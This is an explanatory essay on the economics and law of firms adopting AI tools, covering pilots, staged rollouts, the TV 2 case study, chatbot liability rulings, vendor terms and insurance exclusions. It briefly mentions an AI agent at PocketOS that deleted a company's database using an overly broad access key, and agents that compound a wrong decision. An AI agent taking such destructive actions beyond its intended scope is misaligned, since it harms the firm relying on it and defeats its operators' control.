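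Firms have more reason to wait when a change is hard to undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, points out that immediate deployment ties a firm to today's models, suppliers, data connections and controls, all of which may age quickly. Cutting staff can be harder to reverse than any of these. Commonwealth Bank could keep the 45 employees it had planned to cut because it changed its mind in time, but a firm that has already let experienced people go has to find and train new ones. Chat assistant subscriptions are easy to cancel, so irreversibility is a weak reason to delay buying a few.

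Waiting also lets a firm learn from other firms' mistakes. Any company that read about PocketOS could check its own access keys and backups the same day. But firms rarely publish their failures, and when they do, the lesson may not apply to another firm's tasks. And if every firm waited, there would be no mistakes to learn from.

### What a pilot is worth

Option value is economists' term for the advantage of being able to decide later, with better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected gain of $300. Waiting a year and building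 only if the price rises has an expected gain of $386, so the firm should wait even though building now looks profitable. If the factory costs less than $642, the revenue lost by waiting outweighs the benefit of knowing the price, and the firm should build at once.

Waiting has an advantage only if the firm can't get its money back after investing and can invest later instead. In the example, the firm also learns the price just by waiting, whereas it usually has to try an AI tool to learn whether it suits the work. Suppose a full rollout costs 100 and returns either 160 or 20, with equal chance, and a pilot costing 5 shows the firm which return it would get.

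| Plan | Gain in the good case | Gain in the bad case | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full rollout now | 60 | −80 | −10 |
| Pilot, then rollout only in the good case | 55 | −5 | 25 |

The pilot turns an expected loss of 10 into an expected gain of 25, because the firm can stop before it spends the 100. The firm therefore starts early but waits to commit. Knowledge at Wharton's *Generative AI Won't Create Value on Its Own* similarly recommends experimenting while delaying major commitments, but warns that competitors may move first.

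Delay can eliminate the expected gain from a pilot. If the pilot takes so long that the good case returns 130 instead of 160, the expected gain falls to 10, and if the good case returns only 110, the gain is zero. Even then, rolling out immediately would be worse than doing nothing. Immediate rollout becomes the best choice only when failure is less costly. If the bad case returned 60 instead of 20, immediate rollout would have an expected gain of 10, and it would beat the pilot if delay reduced the good-case return by more than 30.

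A misleading pilot also reduces the gain. If it gives the wrong answer one time in five, whichever case holds, the expected gain is

(0.4 × 60) − (0.1 × 80) − 5 = 11.

The pilot has to be right about 64% of the time to be worth its cost. Many pilots are biased in the tool's favour, for example because the firm gives it to its keenest staff. A pilot that always passes a good tool but also passes a bad tool half the time has an expected gain of only 5.

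An older hospital tool, which was not an LLM, shows how this can happen. Epic, an American maker of medical records software, sold a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that it looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Small pilots can also miss rare errors and problems that appear only at scale, such as a manager having 12 hours of memos to check each day.

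*Pilot Early, Commit Late* reaches the same conclusion more generally. Technical progress makes AI more valuable but also gives firms more reason to postpone commitments they can't reverse. A pilot is better than both immediate deployment and passive waiting if it is cheap enough and the firm learns enough from it about its own work. The case for deploying now is stronger if the firm can learn more from full production than from a pilot.

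### When the harm falls on others

A pilot that seems to cost a firm little may still harm its customers, so several economists have studied the best speed of adoption for society. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a year of full use brings benefits of 10 but has an even chance of also doing damage of 20. Full use in the first year is certain to reveal the damage if it exists, while half-scale use has an even chance of revealing it. Society then decides how much AI to use in the second year. Over the two years, Gans's model gives these expected gains:

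| Use in the first year | If society can undo adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Full | 5 | 0 |

If adoption is reversible, it is best to adopt fully, see what happens and stop if necessary. If it is irreversible, a smaller start is better, because society has to live with whatever it has already adopted.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans attributes much of the disagreement to their assumption that the risks become clear over time however little anyone uses the technology, which makes waiting an easy way to learn about them. Both accounts partly fit LLM tools. Researchers can find out in a laboratory that a tool invents citations, but PocketOS learned what its access key could do only when an agent used it. Gans's case for faster adoption also depends on someone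 noticing the damage. If a medical note omits an allergy and nobody traces the patient's reaction back to it, wider use causes more harm and people learn little from it.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage they cause. As a remedy, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose that a regulator cap how much the use of a technology can grow in each period, then adjust the cap as evidence comes in from use and from the passage of time. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows. The regulator would still need to measure use and harm, which is difficult when firms don't measure them. A company's board could apply the same idea to a department whose errors take up other departments' time.

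### Is adoption too slow?

Baumann and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity and not for the ECB, take their experiment as a sign that firms are investing too little in AI, because firms planned to invest more once they learned how many domestic rivals had invested. They add that gaps between countries may reinforce themselves. If firms respond mainly to domestic rivals, those in a country with little AI see little reason to invest, which keeps adoption there low.

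The experiment did not test whether the extra investment would pay off. The estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4% at European firms better supports the view that adoption is too slow, though the gains were largest at medium-sized and large firms. In theory, there may also be too little adoption because an early adopter's experience helps other firms, which don't pay for it. But an early adopter's errors may also hurt customers, who aren't compensated, and that leads to too much adoption. Which effect is larger probably varies by use. A firm that tests AI on internal spreadsheets mostly risks its own time, while a hospital that tests it on medical notes also puts patients at risk.

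In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They accept that slowing down can give people time to shape those effects, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Where a tool already makes fewer serious errors than people do, each month of waiting allows harm that the tool would have prevented.

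Their essay announces a research organisation and sets out its views, but doesn't test them. If those views are right, a firm that waits for a better model will still have most of the work of reorganising to do when the model arrives. So will a firm that buys licences for everyone without changing how they work. Kapoor and colleagues suggest asking whether an obstacle can be made smaller. In drug development, for example, where clinical trials are the slow part, they ask how trials could become faster without losing their purpose. An employer could ask the same about a three-month approval process for AI tools.

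### What a staged rollout looks like

In a staged rollout, a firm gives a tool more work and more access only as the evidence for it improves. Take a hypothetical property manager that wants an LLM tool to handle tenants' repair requests:

| Stage | What the tool may do | Condition for expansion | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past requests | Sort 300 old requests, with no access to live systems | No emergency classed as routine | It misses a gas leak |
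| Drafts | Write replies, which staff check and send | Checking takes less than half as long as writing | Missed errors exceed the rate in staff's own replies |
| Limited action | Book routine repairs below a set price, which staff can cancel | Tenants report no more unsolved problems than before | A booking goes beyond its permissions |

If all 300 old requests are emergencies and the tool gets every one right, the firm can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than about 1% of similar emergencies. If only 30 of them are emergencies, the firm can be equally confident only that the tool misses fewer than about 10%. The firm should therefore test the tool on many requests of the kind where it most fears errors.

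Limits on access matter most in the last stage. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. So the firm also needs to know how quickly it can stop the tool, which it can find out by practising.

Managers should write down the conditions before they see any results, because the people who run a pilot usually want it to succeed. According to the Jamaica Gleaner column, many pilots and AI task forces are visible but don't change how the company makes decisions. If no result would lead the company to withdraw, the pilot still costs 5 but has no option value.

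There is little direct evidence that staged rollouts do better than full ones. No published study appears to compare the two at similar firms, and a simple comparison would mislead because firms that stage their rollouts are probably more careful in other ways. The theoretical support is stronger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the best policy has two stages, in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited experiment, then uses the results to release or withdraw the system.

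Introducing a tool in stages lets a firm compare people who have it with those still waiting, which it can't do if everyone gets the tool on the same day. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used this comparison to study a software company that gave its support agents a tool at different times. Similarly, MedTech learned what its quota of 200 queries had been producing only because some branches lowered it before others.

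### TV 2's unplanned rollout

The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 let its staff adopt AI largely from the bottom up. For *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation*, Moe, Berntzen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people there between January and March 2026. They also used an internal survey from October 2025, which 260 of about 1,000 employees answered.

| Unit (respondents) | Use AI | Use it daily | Users who find it highly valuable |
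|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial A (36) | 92% | 56% | 64% |
| Product and technology (98) | 91% | 47% | 71% |
| Production (48) | 69% | 29% | 46% |
| Editorial B (17) | 59% | 18% | 20% |
| All respondents (260) | 82% | 38% | 59% |

Only ten respondents in Editorial B used AI, so the 20% is two people. Still, the two editorial units differ greatly in how much they use AI, which the study attributes to the kind of content they make and their work cultures.

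Staff at TV 2 were free to experiment with AI tools, and many did. One interviewee described the culture as "anything goes". But people chose different tools and seldom discussed them, so useful methods stayed within single teams. Employees also interpreted the general guidelines differently. One pitch for a television show included an AI-generated picture of a house at the edge of a forest, and staff couldn't find the location because it didn't exist.

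One software team had written its own rules for AI. One of its developers used AI throughout the work, while another distrusted it. After a fault in live software was linked to AI-generated code, the sceptic began checking the enthusiast's work more closely, and others became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast stopped promoting AI. The team had identified several trial projects worth pursuing but carried out none.

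Moe and colleagues conclude that disagreement over AI weakened the team's collaboration and kept it from changing how it worked. They rely on an interviewee's account, so something else may have caused the conflict, and a staged rollout might not have prevented it. But an agreed response to a failure, such as extra tests for a certain kind of code, would have given the team an alternative to arguing about a colleague. Lessons also did not spread well within TV 2, where one interviewee said, "We do not need more best practices. We need worst-case examples." If lessons spread poorly even within one company, that weakens the idea that organisations can learn from others' mistakes without effort.

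## Who is held responsible when an adopted tool fails?

A staged rollout takes time and money, and an organisation has more reason to spend them if it would have to pay for the tool's failures. Recent rulings and vendors' contracts mostly leave the cost of a failure with the organisation that adopted the tool, but only when someone notices and pursues it.

### Why it matters who pays

Suppose a year of testing costs a firm €30,000 and cuts the harm its AI tool does from €100,000 to €40,000. Testing is worthwhile for the firm and its customers together, because it prevents €60,000 of harm. But the firm gains only if it would otherwise have to pay for more than half of that harm. If customers notice and claim for only a fifth of it, testing saves the firm €12,000, which is less than the €30,000 it costs.

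The liability rule also affects how widely a firm uses a tool. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell showed that either rule can lead firms to take care, but only strict liability makes them count the harm that remains despite that care when they decide how much of an activity to do. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has tested its chatbot properly would owe nothing for the remaining errors, so the rule would give it no reason to limit how many customers the chatbot serves.

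### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied on 17 November. The airline refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

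Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (His arithmetic contains two slips of C$10, both at Moffatt's expense.)

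The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind courts. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the Moffatt ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't supply the contract terms it relied on, so a company with a clear disclaimer and good test records might do better. The chatbot may not have used an LLM, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the type of software, and the lawyer Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental development of existing law.

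Awards of this size give a company little reason to test its tools. If 1,000 passengers each lost as much as Moffatt and 20 of them claimed successfully, the airline would pay about C$16,000 for losses of C$650,000.

### Later rulings

A higher court reached a similar result in Germany on 12 May 2026. The chatbot of a cosmetic clinic had told users that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. A consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued the clinic and has published the judgment. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected each of the clinic's main defences:

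| The clinic's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The chatbot worked autonomously | The clinic set the chatbot's limits and could change them |
| The material supplied to it was correct | The clinic should have foreseen that it might invent an answer to such an obvious question |
| An outside company built it | The clinic answers for its contractor |
| Users know that AI makes mistakes | Many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's |

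After the complaint, the clinic easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". The court concluded that the clinic could reasonably have done this before launch. It did not decide whether a company would also be responsible if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

The court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Nobody had to prove a loss, so this kind of case can deter errors that cost each customer too little to sue over. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

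The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for what companies' chatbots tell customers. The two cases don't quite establish strict liability. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, and the German clinic did not have to pay damages.

Later in May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim order against Google, whose AI search summaries had linked a publisher to fraud by confusing it with other companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, but the court attributed the summaries to Google. The court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

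China's Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient with the developer of a chatbot that had given a user false information about a university campus and a promise of ¥100,000 if the information was wrong. The court dismissed the user's claim because the developer had used common methods of improving accuracy and had warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The user had also not shown any concrete harm. Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is final. The difference from Moffatt's case is reasonable in one respect, because an airline can check its chatbot's answers about its own fares, while the developer of a general chatbot can't check every answer.

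As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable decision in the United States. A lawsuit over hiring may show whether the vendor shares responsibility with the adopter. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination, arguing that it acted as their agent (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). The court has let the case proceed on that theory but has not found that Workday discriminated. The court has also ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns that employers may face claims of their own.

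### What vendors promise

A firm that has to compensate a customer may hope to recover the money from the company that supplied the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, leave little room for that:

| Issue | Position under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Anthropic does not promise that outputs are accurate or complete |
| Checking | The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them |
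| Lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses | Neither side pays |
| Other losses | Neither side pays more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months |
| Claims by outsiders | Anthropic covers claims that outputs or paid use infringe intellectual property, with exceptions |

These limits apply as far as the law allows. The cap is low for a typical customer. Ramp's median business spent $11.38 per employee on AI in July 2026. At that rate, a firm with 50 employees that spent all its AI budget with one provider for a year could recover at most about $6,800. The terms also exclude lost data, which would matter to a company that lost its database to an agent, as PocketOS did. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of its agents and for supervising them.

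The adopter is therefore responsible to both its supplier and its users. Anthropic requires its customers to tell their own users to check factual claims before relying on them. But the tribunal in Moffatt's case and the court in Hamm refused to make consumers check, so such a warning may not protect the adopter.

There is good reason to put much of the responsibility on adopters, because the developer doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to suggest names for a cat or to explain refund rules, and only the adopter can decide who checks the answers. But the adopter can't retrain the model, and a developer that pays for few of its model's errors has less reason to reduce them. Competition gives it some reason to do so if buyers can tell which model is more reliable.

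The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some of the cost back to manufacturers. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and doesn't let manufacturers exclude their liability by contract. However, only individuals can claim, and only for injury and certain damage to property or data, so a firm can't use it to recover its own business losses.

### Insurers write AI out of their policies

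Until recently, many firms could assume that their ordinary business insurance covered mistakes made with AI, because the policies didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. A lawyer told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. The insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" exclusion, according to Jones Day (2026).

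By November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). It is unclear how many firms have lost cover. Use of the standard exclusions varies by insurer, state and renewal date (MoneyGeek, *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*). Jones Day says cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. A report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

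Insurers are also starting to sell cover for AI. In October 2026 the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor its clients' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). But most companies haven't bought such policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, 2026).

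### How premiums could reward testing

Insurance can make firms less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. It can also make them more careful if the premium depends on their precautions. For example, suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year that an AI agent causes a loss of €1 million, and that narrow access keys and tested backups would reduce the chance to 0.5%. If the insurer charges 1.4 times the expected loss, these precautions cut the premium from €28,000 to €7,000, so the firm gains if they cost less than €21,000 a year. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones and charges them all the same, the firm can't lower its premium by taking precautions.

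To set such prices, insurers would need evidence that few adopters collect, such as error rates from audited samples and records of how much work a tool did. An insurer with thousands of clients could gather this faster than any one firm, and could require a firm to restore a backup before giving it a discount. Shared models are a harder problem because insurers rely on most clients not having a loss in the same year, and a faulty update to a popular model could harm thousands of clients in one week.

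Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a market of 300 firms with and without AI insurance, using an LLM to make the firms' decisions. After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it wasn't. Over three pairs of runs, an average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.33 without. The result shows how insurance could encourage adoption if firms behaved like the model, but it is not evidence of what real firms do. Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so the simulation can't show whether insured firms would test less.

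### Professional duties to check

Lawyers can't pass their responsibility to a vendor. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule is decades older than LLMs, and courts have used it to punish lawyers for filing invented citations. The rule normally makes the law firm jointly responsible, so the managers who bought the tool also have a reason to care. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

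In June 2025 the High Court in London told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent false citations, because guidance alone had not stopped them. That puts some of the duty on people who can give staff time to check. A rule that punishes only the person who signs can leave a junior lawyer to take the blame for a mistake that a partner's deadline helped cause.

### Duties under EU and US state law

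The EU's AI Act sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing credit. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and report it. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties resemble basic reliability engineering. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

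People still have a remedy despite the delay. The Munich court noted that the Act adds only a complaint to a regulator to their existing rights under national law. Many ordinary tools, including most customer service chatbots, are not high-risk under the Act anyway. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) points to a separate duty, from August 2026, to tell chatbot users that they are communicating with AI.

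California has directly addressed the argument Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or was only partly to blame.

### Does liability slow useful adoption?

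The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. The concern is strongest for small firms, because much of the work of testing doesn't depend on how much a firm uses the tool. The audit described earlier takes about 52 hours of grading for each version of a tool. That is about two seconds per document for a bank that produces 100,000 documents with each version, but more than six minutes per document for a firm that produces 500. A single large claim could also bankrupt a small firm, so it might reasonably decide not to use a tool that would have helped its customers.

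Firms already answer for most mistakes their employees make at work. If they didn't have to answer for a chatbot's mistakes, they would have a reason to replace a careful employee with a less reliable tool. Holding firms liable for AI on the same terms as for employees discourages its use mainly where it causes more harm than people do, or where nobody can yet tell whether it does. Euro area firms most often name a lack of AI skills, not liability, as an obstacle.

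Small firms could avoid much of the cost without an exemption from liability. They can use AI for drafts that someone reads before they go to a customer, or share test results through a trade association. They can also look for a supplier that tests its product for their kind of work and accepts responsibility for its errors. An exemption would save them money too, but it would leave the losses with customers, who can't test the tool at all.
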